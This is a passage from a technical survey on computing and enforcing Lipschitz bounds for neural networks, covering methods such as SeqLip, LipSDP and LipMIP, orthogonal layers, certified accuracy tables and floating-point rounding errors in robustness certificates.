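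Training can nevertheless close much of the gap between certificates and attacks. When Tsuzuku and colleagues trained their small network to have large margins relative to its bound, the three ratios fell from 39.9, 1.13 and 1.82 to 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15. The median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02, slightly more than the median distance at which DeepFool changed the labels of the ordinary network.

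## Tighter bounds computed from the weights

For a network that is already trained, a better calculation can narrow the gap between certificates and attacks. The norm-product bound does not account for mismatched directions or inactive units. Several methods use information about both from the weights to compute smaller bounds, but they need much more time and memory.

### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

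The local Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network depends on which units are active, so finding the network's Lipschitz constant means finding the largest local constant over all the activation patterns that inputs can produce. A network with 300 hidden units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2×10⁹⁰.

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer. Their proof uses networks that add up n ReLU units with linearly independent weight vectors. Every combination of active and inactive units then occurs for some input, and the gradient is the sum of the active units' weight vectors. The Lipschitz constant is therefore the length of the longest such sum. Finding it is a form of maximising a convex quadratic function over a hypercube, which is NP-hard.

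Approximating the Lipschitz constant is also hard in the worst case. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, show that, under the exponential time hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of d^(1−c) of the true constant for any c above 0, where d is the size of the network's description. The guaranteed factor must therefore grow almost in proportion to d. Their theorem covers distances measured by the sum of the absolute changes to all entries (the ℓ1 norm) or by the largest absolute change (the ℓ∞ norm), but not Euclidean distance.

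These results concern the hardest networks and large regions of input space. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) notes that, within a small enough radius of an input, the local Lipschitz constant can be computed to any accuracy in polynomial time.

### Two small test cases

Two networks with one input, two neurons and one output are small enough to check by hand. The first computes the absolute value:

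f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|.

Its Lipschitz constant is 1. The weights are (1, −1) in the first layer and (1, 1) in the second, each with norm √2, so the norm-product bound is 2. The second network is

g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x − 1).

It equals x for positive x, 0 between −1 and 0, and x + 1 below −1. Its Lipschitz constant is also 1, and its norm-product bound is also 2. In both networks, the two neurons are never active at the same time.

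### SeqLip

SeqLip, Scaman and Virmaux's method, starts from the matrix product that gives a network's local Lipschitz constant, as in the calculation for AlexNet. It lets each activation slope in that product take any value from 0 to 1, even in combinations that no input can produce, and looks for the combination that maximizes the product's norm.

For f, the slope of the output is σ₁ − σ₂, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the slopes of the two neurons. Its largest absolute value is 1, so SeqLip is exact. For g, the slope is σ₁ + σ₂. SeqLip allows both neurons to be active at once, so this sum can reach 2 and the bound is no better than the norm product.

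In deeper networks there are too many combinations to search together, so SeqLip splits the problem:

1. Decompose each weight matrix into input directions, stretching factors (the singular values) and output directions.
2. Divide the stretching of each inner matrix between the hidden layers on either side, by giving each the square roots of the singular values. The first and last matrices have only one neighbouring hidden layer, which takes all their stretching.
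3. For each hidden layer, find the slopes that maximise the norm of the resulting factor.
4. Multiply these maxima.

A factor is small if no choice of slopes can align the directions that two consecutive matrices amplify most. In f these directions are (1, −1)/√2 and (1, 1)/√2, which are perpendicular. Switching off one neuron raises their inner product from 0 to 1/2, so the bound is half the norm product, which is 1. For two random directions in a wide layer, the best slopes give an inner product of about 1/π. If each matrix had one dominant singular value, SeqLip would therefore divide the norm product by about π at every hidden layer, or by about 97 in total for a network with five weight matrices. The reduction is usually smaller for trained networks, because their matrices have several large singular values.

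Scaman and Virmaux tested the method on fully connected networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer. With only two inputs, a grid search gives a good estimate of the true constant.

| Layers | Norm product | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.10 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

In a comparison with grid search at ten layers, SeqLip's bound was smaller than the norm product by a factor of nearly 8 but still 144 times the grid-search value. For a ten-layer convolutional network trained on MNIST, SeqLip lowered the bound from 4.5 million to 820,000, while the largest local constant found in a search was 108.

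Checking every combination of slopes is feasible only for layers of up to about 20 neurons. For larger layers, Scaman and Virmaux use gradient ascent, which may miss the maximum, so the result is an unproven estimate of an upper bound. The error was at most 1% wherever they could compute the exact maximum. For AlexNet, they also kept only the 200 largest singular values of each layer. The norm product was 36.2 million, and the SeqLip estimate was 6.6 times smaller, at 5.45 million. They list the Lipschitz constant of max pooling as 1. If they used that value for AlexNet's three overlapping pooling steps, both figures are too small by a factor of 8.

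The paper makes the opposite error for the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function, by overstating its constant, which it also gives as 1. Luo and colleagues prove that the correct value is 1/4, so each sigmoid layer adds an unnecessary factor of four to the norm product.

### LiPopt

*Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (Latorre, Rolland and Cevher, 2020) introduced LiPopt, which also lets the slopes vary freely between 0 and 1. LiPopt computes a proven upper bound on the maximum, whereas gradient ascent approaches the maximum from below.

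It first writes the change in the output as a polynomial in the slopes and the direction of the input change. For f the polynomial is t(σ₁ − σ₂), with t between −1 and 1. To prove that it never exceeds a number λ, one can write λ minus the polynomial as a sum of products that cannot be negative. The allowed factors are σ and 1 − σ for each slope, and 1 + t and 1 − t for the direction. For f, this works with λ = 1:

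1 − t(σ₁ − σ₂) = ½(1 + t)(1 − σ₁) + ½(1 + t)σ₂ + ½(1 − t)σ₁ + ½(1 − t)(1 − σ₂).

All four terms on the right are at least 0, so the bound is 1, which is exact. For g, the polynomial is t(σ₁ + σ₂), which reaches 2, so LiPopt has the same limitation as SeqLip.

The coefficients of the products, here all ½, are the unknowns. They enter the equation linearly, so finding the smallest λ is a linear program. Allowing products with more factors gives a hierarchy of larger programs, each with a bound at least as tight as the one before. The products need at least as many factors as the network has weight matrices, because the polynomial multiplies the direction by one slope from every hidden layer.

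The layer-wise program has only a few unknowns, but LiPopt takes every weight as input and needs one unknown per product. A network with 784 inputs and 500 hidden neurons has 1,284 variables and about 2.8 billion products of up to three factors. Latorre and colleagues make the programs much smaller by using missing connections between neurons, which helps most when the network is sparse. In experiments with the ℓ∞ norm on random and MNIST-trained networks, their programs could give tighter bounds than earlier methods.

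*Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2022) compared LiPopt with its own semidefinite method. On most random networks with 80 inputs and 80 hidden neurons, the semidefinite method was faster than LiPopt's degree-3 linear program and gave much better bounds. The degree-4 program gave still tighter bounds, but it was slower and ran out of memory on some of the networks. On a trained, fully connected network with 784 inputs and 500 hidden neurons, even the degree-3 program needed too much memory.

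### LipSDP

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, describe each activation function by a quadratic inequality. Suppose a neuron's input changes by v and its output by d. If the slope is always between 0 and 1, then d lies between 0 and v, so

d(v − d) ≥ 0.

LipSDP gives the inequality of each neuron i a non-negative multiplier t_i. It then looks for multipliers and the smallest ρ for which

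(output change)² + 2 Σ t_i d_i(v_i − d_i) ≤ ρ · (input change)²

holds for all numbers d_i, including those that no input could produce. In the actual network the sum is never negative, so the squared output change alone is at most ρ times the squared input change, and √ρ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

For f, let the input change by e. The inputs of the two neurons then change by e and −e. With both multipliers equal to 1, the left side is

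(d₁ + d₂)² + 2d₁(e − d₁) + 2d₂(−e − d₂) = e² − (e − d₁ + d₂)².

This is at most e², so ρ = 1 and the bound is exact. For g, LipSDP gives 2, because its inequalities also allow both neurons to be active.

A quadratic expression is never positive if its matrix has no positive eigenvalue. Minimising ρ under such a condition is a semidefinite program, which general-purpose solvers can handle if the matrix is not too large. In deeper networks, the change in a layer's input is a weight matrix times the change in the previous layer's output, so a single condition covers all the layers. LipSDP therefore avoids the splitting that loosens SeqLip's bound.

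With one hidden layer, LipSDP's bound is never worse than the norm product, because setting every neuron's multiplier to the squared norm of the last weight matrix already gives the norm product. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) uses half this value to argue that the program always has a solution. That is true, but half is not always enough to prove it. For a single ReLU, a multiplier of ½ turns the left side into d² + d(e − d) = d · e, which can exceed ρe² for any ρ if d is large enough.

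Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three versions of LipSDP, and the most accurate of them was wrong. It assumed that the difference between two neurons obeys the same inequality as a single neuron:

(d₁ − d₂)((v₁ − v₂) − (d₁ − d₂)) ≥ 0.

Suppose one ReLU's input rises from 0 to 1 and another's rises from −1 to 0. Both inputs change by 1, but the outputs change by 1 and 0, so the left side is 1 · (0 − 1) = −1.

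The error can make the bound meaningless. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The inputs of its two neurons always change by the same amount, which reduces the false inequality to −(d₁ − d₂)² ≥ 0. A multiplier of ½ then cancels the squared output change, and the method returns a bound of 0. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) exposed the error with a network that resembles a cosine and has a constant of about 1, for which the original theorem allowed arbitrarily small bounds. The versions with one multiplier per neuron, or a single shared multiplier, are correct, and later methods build on them.

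### Comparison with the exact constant

Jordan and Dimakis developed LipMIP to measure how loose such bounds are. It computes the exact constant over a bounded region for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, using a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU has a variable that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 otherwise. Some constraints tie this variable to the unit's input, and others define the gradient in terms of the variables of all the units. The solver searches for the input with the largest gradient. For g, these constraints rule out both neurons being active, so LipMIP finds the correct value of 1.

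The proof excludes networks in which too many ReLUs switch at the same point, because the chain rule can fail there. For example, 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x, but PyTorch computes its slope at 0 as 2. Almost all networks avoid this problem.

Jordan and Dimakis compared eight methods on two kinds of network. The first kind distinguished ones from sevens in MNIST and had three hidden layers of 20 neurons. They examined it only within ℓ∞ boxes of size 0.1. The second kind had ten inputs and hidden layers of 20, 30 and 20 neurons, and was trained on synthetic data. They examined it over the whole unit cube. The table shows average errors relative to the exact constant, where +100% means twice the true value.

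| Method | MNIST error | Seconds | Synthetic error | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sampled gradient | −42% | 0.33 | −33% | 0.30 |
| CLEVER | −37% | 20.6 | +28% | 1.8 |
| LipMIP | 0 | 69.2 | 0 | 38.8 |
| LipMIP without whole numbers | +39% | 0.23 | +362% | 0.03 |
| FastLip | +63% | 0.002 | +388% | 0.001 |
| LipSDP | +114% | 20.6 | +39% | 2.7 |
| SeqLip | +120% | 0.02 | +99% | 0.02 |
| Norm product | +213% | under 0.001 | +997% | under 0.001 |

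The ranking depends on the size of the region. FastLip computes a range for each neuron's input to determine which ReLUs cannot switch. This fixes many of them in a small box but few over the whole cube. LipSDP and SeqLip bound the constant over all inputs, so their bounds do not change with the size of the region. The norm product looks especially poor partly because it applies to Euclidean distance, and converting it to the other norm multiplies it by the square root of the number of inputs. CLEVER's estimate was too low in one experiment and too high in the other, so it is not safe to use as either a lower or an upper bound.

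These networks have only 60 or 70 hidden neurons, and LipMIP's running time can grow exponentially with network size. If the solver stops early, it still returns a valid upper bound. Jordan and Dimakis also found that the absolute errors of the other methods grew as a network was trained, so accuracy on untrained networks is a poor guide to accuracy on trained ones.

Other exact methods use branch and bound. *LipBaB* (2021) divides the input region into parts and computes an upper bound on the local constant in each. It keeps dividing until the bound reaches the desired precision, and it works for any p-norm. *ExLipBaB* (2026) extends this approach to piecewise linear networks in general. It searches the polyhedra on which such a network is linear for the one where its operator norm is largest. At each step it splits the group of polyhedra with the highest upper bound. It can discard a whole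 group whose upper bound is below a value already found. In the worst case it must still examine an exponential number of polyhedra.

### Splitting a convolutional network into blocks

LipSDP's matrix has one row for each input and each hidden neuron. A convolutional layer has one neuron per channel at each position, so even a small network produces a very large matrix. Sulehman and Mu (2024) estimated in *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* that their machine, with 20 processor cores and 120 gigabytes of memory, could handle about 1,400 rows. Their MNIST network needs 3,664 rows for just its 784 inputs and the 2,880 neurons in its first layer.

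They cut the output of a group of layers into a d×d grid of blocks. Each block depends on only part of the input, so LipSDP can bound it separately, and all the blocks can run in parallel. If the blocks have constants L₁, L₂ and so on, the squared output changes add up, which gives the valid bound

√(L₁² + L₂² + …).

Sulehman and Mu instead use the fourth root of the sum of the fourth powers, which is smaller. This formula can give a value below the true norm when blocks share inputs, as neighbouring blocks of a convolution do. For example, suppose a 2×2 filter of ones slides over a 3×3 image and each of the four outputs is a block. Each block has constant 2, so their formula gives 64^(1/4) ≈ 2.83. The true operator norm is 3, and the valid formula gives 4.

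Their published estimates are therefore not proven bounds. For the MNIST network, with two convolutional layers, the estimate was 65.8 after 864 seconds, compared with a norm product of 91.3. If the blocks have similar constants, the valid formula raises the result by a factor of √d for each group of layers. Even a single 2×2 split would then give about 93, slightly worse than the norm product. For a CIFAR-10 network with five convolutional layers, the estimate was 1.48 million after 445 seconds, compared with a norm product of 373 million. That improvement is probably too large for the correction to remove.

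### One condition per layer

*Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* splits LipSDP's large matrix condition into a small condition for each layer. For fully connected networks, this loses no accuracy. The method, GLipSDP, gives every layer a matrix that weights the energy of the difference between two signals, and requires that the weighted energy not increase from one layer to the next. This energy starts as γ² times the energy of the input difference and ends as the energy of the output difference, so γ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The layer-wise linear program tracks energy in a similar way, but uses a single number per layer, so it weights all directions equally.

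For convolutions, GLipSDP uses the same weighting at every pixel and represents the filter as a system that sweeps across the image, storing the pixels it still needs. The size of the condition then depends on the number of channels and the filter size, but not on the image size. Sharing one weighting makes the bound somewhat looser than LipSDP's, since the best weighting might differ between pixels.

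For a network of two convolutional layers with eight channels on 14×14 inputs, LipSDP took more than 5,000 times as long as GLipSDP. LipSDP ran out of memory on every larger network in the test, while GLipSDP handled up to 16 layers with 32 channels on a laptop. The table shows results for trained classifiers. "Split" means that the network was too large to bound as a whole, so the bound is the product of bounds on its parts.

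| Dataset | Network | GLipSDP | Norm product | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-5 (2 convolutional, 3 fully connected layers) | 201.5 | 423.7 | 126 |
| MNIST | 2 convolutional, 2 fully connected | 7.04 | 16.06 | 909 |
| MNIST | 4 convolutional, 3 fully connected | 556,000 (split) | 16.2 million | 2,659 |
| MNIST | 18-layer residual, fully connected | 7,265 | 443,500 | 59 |
| MNIST | 18-layer residual, convolutional | 362 million | 782 million | 98 |
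| CIFAR-10 | LeNet-5 | 3,183 | 4,876 | 152 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 convolutional, 2 fully connected | 12.1 million (split) | 16.9 million | 8,729 |

The bounds are between 1.4 and 61 times smaller than the norm products. Whether this makes a certificate useful depends on how large the norm product is. With a margin of 5, the bound of 7.04 gives a certified radius of 0.50, against 0.22 from the norm product. For the convolutional residual network, GLipSDP gives a radius of about 10⁻⁸, which is useless in practice. Applying LipSDP to each residual block lowered the bound to 97.8 million, but took more than 21 hours.

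### Deeper networks and smaller regions

ECLipsE, a related method, also works through the network one layer at a time. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) points out that ECLipsE stores only a fixed number of matrices, so its memory use does not grow with depth, whereas LipSDP's condition grows with every added layer.

Treating the layers as fully independent loses the advantage over the norm product. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) shows that when each layer has its own separate condition, the best value for a layer is its squared operator norm. The product of these values is the squared norm-product bound. The weightings in GLipSDP avoid this because they carry information about directions from one layer to the next.

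*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) tightens the bound by restricting the inputs to a small region. There, some activation functions use only part of their usual range of slopes, and the paper proves that narrower ranges never loosen the bound. For g on inputs between 1 and 2, the first neuron always has slope 1 and the second always has slope 0, so the bound falls from 2 to the correct value of 1. On inputs between −2 and 2, both neurons can still switch between slopes, and the bound stays at 2.

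Wide layers remain an obstacle. GLipSDP ran out of memory on the two classifiers in the table that have fully connected layers of 512 neurons, and could bound them only in parts, while AlexNet's fully connected layers have 4,096 neurons. In 2025, Syed and Hu still described methods based on LipSDP as much less scalable than the norm product, despite progress in splitting them into smaller problems. SeqLip gives a smaller number than the norm product for a network as large as AlexNet, but that number is not a proven bound because of the approximations SeqLip needs at that size.

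## Networks built to have a small Lipschitz constant

For some trained networks, even the tighter calculations give certified radii too small to use. The alternative is to constrain the layers during training to keep the norm-product bound small. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, and a certificate requires only the class scores. Unlike scattering networks, which also have a Lipschitz constant of 1, these networks learn their filters. Brau and colleagues sort the methods by whether they enforce the limit in the loss, in a formula that converts free parameters into weights, or in the optimiser.

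### Parseval networks

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, kept the constant of every hidden layer close to 1 throughout training. They aimed for weight matrices whose rows have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, because all the singular values of such a matrix are 1. Gradient descent destroys this property, so they followed each gradient step with the correction

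W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW,

which changes every singular value σ to (1 + β)σ − βσ³ and so moves it towards 1. With β = 1/2, three corrections take a singular value from 0.8 to 0.944, 0.995 and 0.99997. Cisse and colleagues made only one correction per step, with β = 0.0003 on CIFAR-10, which removes about 0.06% of a small deviation. The singular values in their trained networks clustered tightly around 1, but nothing guaranteed that they stayed at or below it.

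They also replaced the sum at each skip connection with a weighted average. If both branches have Lipschitz constant 1, their sum can have constant 2, but their weighted average has a constant of at most 1.

On CIFAR-10, the Parseval network labelled 96.3% of test images correctly, compared with 95.6% for an ordinary network of the same design. Under a single-step attack with perturbations about 1% as long as the image, the Parseval network scored 81.8%, the ordinary network 76.6%, and an ordinary network trained on adversarial examples 86.8%. Cisse and colleagues did not certify robustness for any image, and they limited the last layer only with weight decay, a mild penalty on large weights.

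### Rescaling a convolution

Perpendicular rows alone do not limit a convolution's norm, because its windows overlap. A one-dimensional filter of width 3 uses each sample in three windows, so writing out all the windows triples the signal's energy. Cisse and colleagues therefore divide the layer's output by √3. For a 3×3 filter on an image, the divisor is 3 by the same argument.

Dividing by √3 is exactly right for the filter (1, 1, 1)/√3, which triples the energy of a constant signal. But the filter (0, 1, 0) only copies its input, so dividing its output by √3 shrinks the signal unnecessarily. Ten such layers would shrink it by a factor of 243.

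A later method, the almost-orthogonal layer (AOL), adapts the divisor to the filter. For a single channel it works as follows:

1. Multiply the filter by every shifted copy of itself and add up each product. For (1, −1) the results are 2 without a shift and −1 for a shift of one sample either way.
2. Add the absolute values of these results, which gives 4.
3. Divide the filter by the square root of that sum, here 2.

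The energy gain at any frequency is a sum of the same results, each multiplied by a complex number of size 1, so it is at most the sum of the results' absolute values. The rescaled filter therefore has norm at most 1. For (0, 1, 0), this sum is 1, so rescaling leaves the filter unchanged.

Rescaling limits the largest gain but does not raise the smaller ones. If both filters in the earlier mismatched pair, (1, −1) and (1, 1), are divided by 2, each has norm 1, so the product of their norms is 1. Applied in sequence, however, they have norm 1/2, so the bound is still too large by a factor of 2.

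### Orthogonal convolutions

The mismatch disappears if a layer has a gain of 1 in every direction, which for a square matrix means that it is orthogonal. With a single channel, very few convolutions are orthogonal. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) states that if the image wraps around at its edges, the only such filters are shifts, possibly with a change of sign. The proof has a gap, and the statement is false for very small images. For example, the filter (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) also preserves all distances on a signal of three samples. The statement holds for any filter less than half as wide as the image. An orthogonal filter must be perpendicular to its shifted copies. If it had two or more non-zero weights, some shift would make only the first and last of them overlap, and their product is not zero.

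With several channels there are many more possibilities. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, construct an orthogonal convolution, which they call BRO, in the frequency domain:

1. Pad the image and a freely learned kernel with zeros, and take the Fourier transform of both. At each frequency the kernel becomes a matrix V with one row per channel and fewer columns than rows.
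2. Compute W = I − 2V(V\*V)⁻¹V\*, where V\* is the conjugate transpose of V.
3. Multiply the channels' values at that frequency by W.
4. Transform back and cut off the padding.

The matrix W is a reflection that reverses the part of a vector in the span of V's columns and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged, so it preserves the vector's length. The convolution then preserves energy by Parseval's formula, and cutting off the padding cannot increase it. Training can change V without breaking the Lipschitz bound as long as V's columns remain linearly independent.

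For example, suppose a layer has two channels, and V has a single column with the entries 1 and e^(−2πiω). Then V\*V = 2, and

W = [ 0, −e^(2πiω) ; −e^(−2πiω), 0 ].

This layer swaps the two channels, reverses their signs and shifts them by one sample in opposite directions. It clearly changes no distance.

The Cayley transform also produces orthogonal matrices, by turning any matrix A with Aᵀ = −A into (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹. Luo and colleagues note that it cannot produce orthogonal matrices that have −1 as an eigenvalue. A BRO matrix has only the eigenvalues 1 and −1, so building a general rotation takes several BRO layers.

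LipNeXt, a network by Hu and colleagues, mixes the channels at each pixel with an orthogonal matrix, then shifts a quarter of the channels by one pixel, some in each of the four directions. It uses these shifts instead of learned spatial filters, and without them accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85.0% to 62.2%. The optimiser updates each mixing matrix by multiplying it by an orthogonal matrix close to the identity. To save time, it computes this factor approximately, and once per pass through the data it replaces each mixing matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

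### Activations that preserve the gradient

A ReLU after an orthogonal layer still discards part of the signal, which loosens the bound. For example, the two-neuron ReLU network for |x| has a norm product of 2. Scaling this network to reduce the norm product to 1 gives |x|/2, whose Lipschitz constant is half the certified bound.

Many networks with constant 1 therefore sort their values instead. The MaxMin activation replaces each pair (a, b) with its larger entry followed by its smaller one. Near any input with a ≠ b, it either leaves the pair unchanged or swaps it, so gradients keep their length. It does not preserve all distances, since (3, −5) and (−5, 3) have the same output. LipNeXt takes the absolute value of three quarters of its channels and leaves the rest unchanged. This is closely related to sorting, because the larger of a and b is (a + b + |a − b|)/2.

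Networks with a small Lipschitz constant can in principle use the ReLU. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that residual ReLU networks with Lipschitz constant 1 can approximate any single-output function with Lipschitz constant 1 on a closed, bounded region.

### Training for a large margin

When the constant is 1, the certified radius is the margin divided by √2, so it depends entirely on the margin the network learns in training. A correct label with a margin of 0.01 is certified only to a distance of 0.007. Researchers usually report results at a radius of 36/255 ≈ 0.141, with pixel values from 0 to 1, which requires a margin of 0.2.

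The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the softmax assigns to the correct class. An ordinary network can lower this loss by multiplying all its scores by a large number, which leaves the certified radius unchanged. A network with constant 1 cannot scale its scores this way, but training can still leave its margins small. A common remedy is to subtract an offset from the correct class's score before the softmax. With an offset of 0.2, an image with a margin of 0.2 counts as a tie, so training continues to widen its margin.

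The loss also divides the scores by a number called the temperature. According to Brau and colleagues, a higher temperature increases the number of images certified at large radii but lowers accuracy on unperturbed images.

Lai and colleagues reduce the loss for images that already have large margins, so that training concentrates on the others. They multiply each image's loss by (1 − p)^β, where p is the probability of the correct class after the offset. With β = 2 and p = 0.9, only 1% of the loss remains. On ImageNet, this raised the share of images that their network both labelled correctly and certified at 36/255 from 36.4% to 37.6%.

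### Why the product can be nearly tight

AlexNet's norm product was far too large mainly because each layer strongly amplified a few directions that the next layer did not. An orthogonal layer scales all directions equally. Near almost every input, MaxMin only reorders values, which is also orthogonal. The local matrix of a stack of such layers is a product of orthogonal matrices and is therefore orthogonal. Its norm is 1, the same as the norm product.

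The argument does not extend to layers that reduce the number of values, and every classifier needs such layers to produce its few class scores. These layers discard some directions, so the scores may change more slowly than the bound allows, and the bound is nearly tight at best.

Brau and colleagues plot how the margin changes around one CIFAR-10 image. For an ordinary 56-layer residual network, the margin was 10.2 at the image but fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with Lipschitz constant 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

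Limiting the norms without making the layers orthogonal gives a looser bound. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested fully connected ReLU networks trained for large margins relative to their norm-product bounds. On CIFAR-10, the certificate covered 46.1% of test images at a radius of 0.141, and attacks showed that at least 33.4% were not robust. The remaining 20.5% were neither certified nor successfully attacked, which Murray takes as a sign that the bound is loose.

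### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. The table gives CIFAR-10 results in per cent, most of them compiled by Hu and colleagues. SLL is a residual layer with a built-in activation. LiResNet estimates its layer norms by power iteration and penalises their product. Lai and colleagues built BRONet from BRO layers.

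| Network | Parameters | Unperturbed | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual network (Cisse and colleagues) | | 95.6 | none | none | none |
| Cayley | 21 million | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL | 236 million | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
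| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet, with generated images | 68 million | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, with generated images | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

The networks in the last two rows were also trained on images generated by a diffusion model. A radius of 36/255 allows one of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image to change by 36 brightness levels, or all of them to change by about 0.65 levels each.

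On ImageNet the figures are lower. Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the two radii.

| Network | Unperturbed, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Unperturbed, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| BRONet | 49.3 | 37.6 | | |
| BRONet, with generated images | 52.3 | 40.7 | | |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

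All these networks are convolutional or, like LipNeXt, use a substitute for convolution. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at comparable radii.

The main alternative for large networks is randomised smoothing. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with any ordinary network and returns the most frequent label. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* is one of several methods that first remove the noise with a diffusion model. If the noise has standard deviation s and the two most frequent labels have probabilities p and q, the certified radius is

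(s/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With s = 0.25, p = 0.99 and q = 0.01, the radius is 0.58. This is also a Lipschitz certificate, since averaging over the noise makes Φ⁻¹(p) change by at most 1/s per unit of distance, whatever the network.

Nobody can compute p and q exactly, so smoothing estimates them from thousands to tens of thousands of network evaluations per image, and the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, typically below 0.1%. But smoothing can certify more images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports about 98.0% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 on MNIST for one smoothing method. Murray's fully connected network reached 95.4% at radius 0.3, though much stronger Lipschitz designs exist.

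### The cost in accuracy

On CIFAR-10, the best network trained without generated images labels 85.0% of unperturbed images correctly, about 11 percentage points fewer than the ordinary network. Orthogonal layers alone do not explain the drop in accuracy, since the Parseval network was slightly more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. Requiring large margins probably matters more. On ImageNet, LipNeXt's accuracy on unperturbed images is 16 points lower when Hu and colleagues train it for radius 1 instead of 36/255.

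Lai and colleagues argue that part of the cost is inherent. They prove that the average margin loss on the training images is at least

(true error rate) − 2 · (complexity) − (a small term),

where complexity measures how well the whole family of networks can fit random labels. A small Lipschitz constant limits the complexity, so they conclude that such networks cannot have large margins on every image. But the inequality only prevents the training loss from falling far below the true error rate. If the error rate is low, it permits a low loss too. Their bound on the complexity is also too large to be informative here. It is the average length of an image divided by the desired margin, about 29/0.2 = 145 for CIFAR-10, while the loss they analyse lies between 0 and 1.

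Larger networks seem to improve accuracy on unperturbed images more than robustness at large radii. When both are trained with generated images, the largest LipNeXt is 5.5 percentage points more accurate than BRONet on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images, but only 1.3 points more accurate at radius 108/255.

A small Lipschitz constant may not inherently limit accuracy, since a robust classifier with a small constant exists whenever the classes are well separated. The remaining obstacle could be too little data. Without generated images, increasing LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters lowered its certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. A network that overfits has enough capacity for its training set. Adding generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy at the same radius by 12 points.

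More data seems the better explanation for much of the gap at these small radii, though Brau and colleagues cite a finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds only about 5% to certified accuracy. Robustness without certificates also takes a lot of data. The best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network they cite used 300 million generated images to reach 74% accuracy under attack. This suggests that much of the need for data comes from robustness itself and not from the Lipschitz constraint.

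### Rounding errors

All these certificates are proofs about real numbers, but a computer rounds the result of almost every operation. Murray shows that rounding can make a certificate false even when the certifier's arithmetic is exact. For three ordinary trained networks, he found pairs of images that the computed network labelled differently, although the certificate ruled this out. The images in these pairs were between about 4×10⁻⁸ and 2×10⁻⁶ apart. A search at the usual radii found no such pairs among the test images.

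Someone who controls the weights can make the problem serious. Murray took an MNIST network, added a bias of one million to every neuron in its last hidden layer, and chose output-layer biases that cancel the effect. The scores hardly change in exact arithmetic, and neither do the certificates, since biases do not affect Lipschitz constants. But the usual 32-bit format stores numbers just below a million in steps of 1/16. Adding 999,999 to a neuron's value of 0.3 and subtracting it again therefore gives 0.3125, and the output layer adds up many such errors.

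The altered network still labelled 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 at radius 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within that radius that the computer labelled differently. Similar changes to a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates.

A larger Lipschitz constant cannot repair this, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray's remedy bounds the rounding error separately. Let L be a Lipschitz bound for the difference between two class scores, E₁ a bound on the rounding error in that difference at the image, and E₂ a bound on the same error anywhere within distance ε. The label is safe if the computed difference exceeds

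L · ε + E₁ + E₂

for every competing class. The proof moves from the computed difference at the image to the exact one, which costs E₁, then to a perturbed image, which costs L · ε, and back to the computed difference there, which costs E₂.

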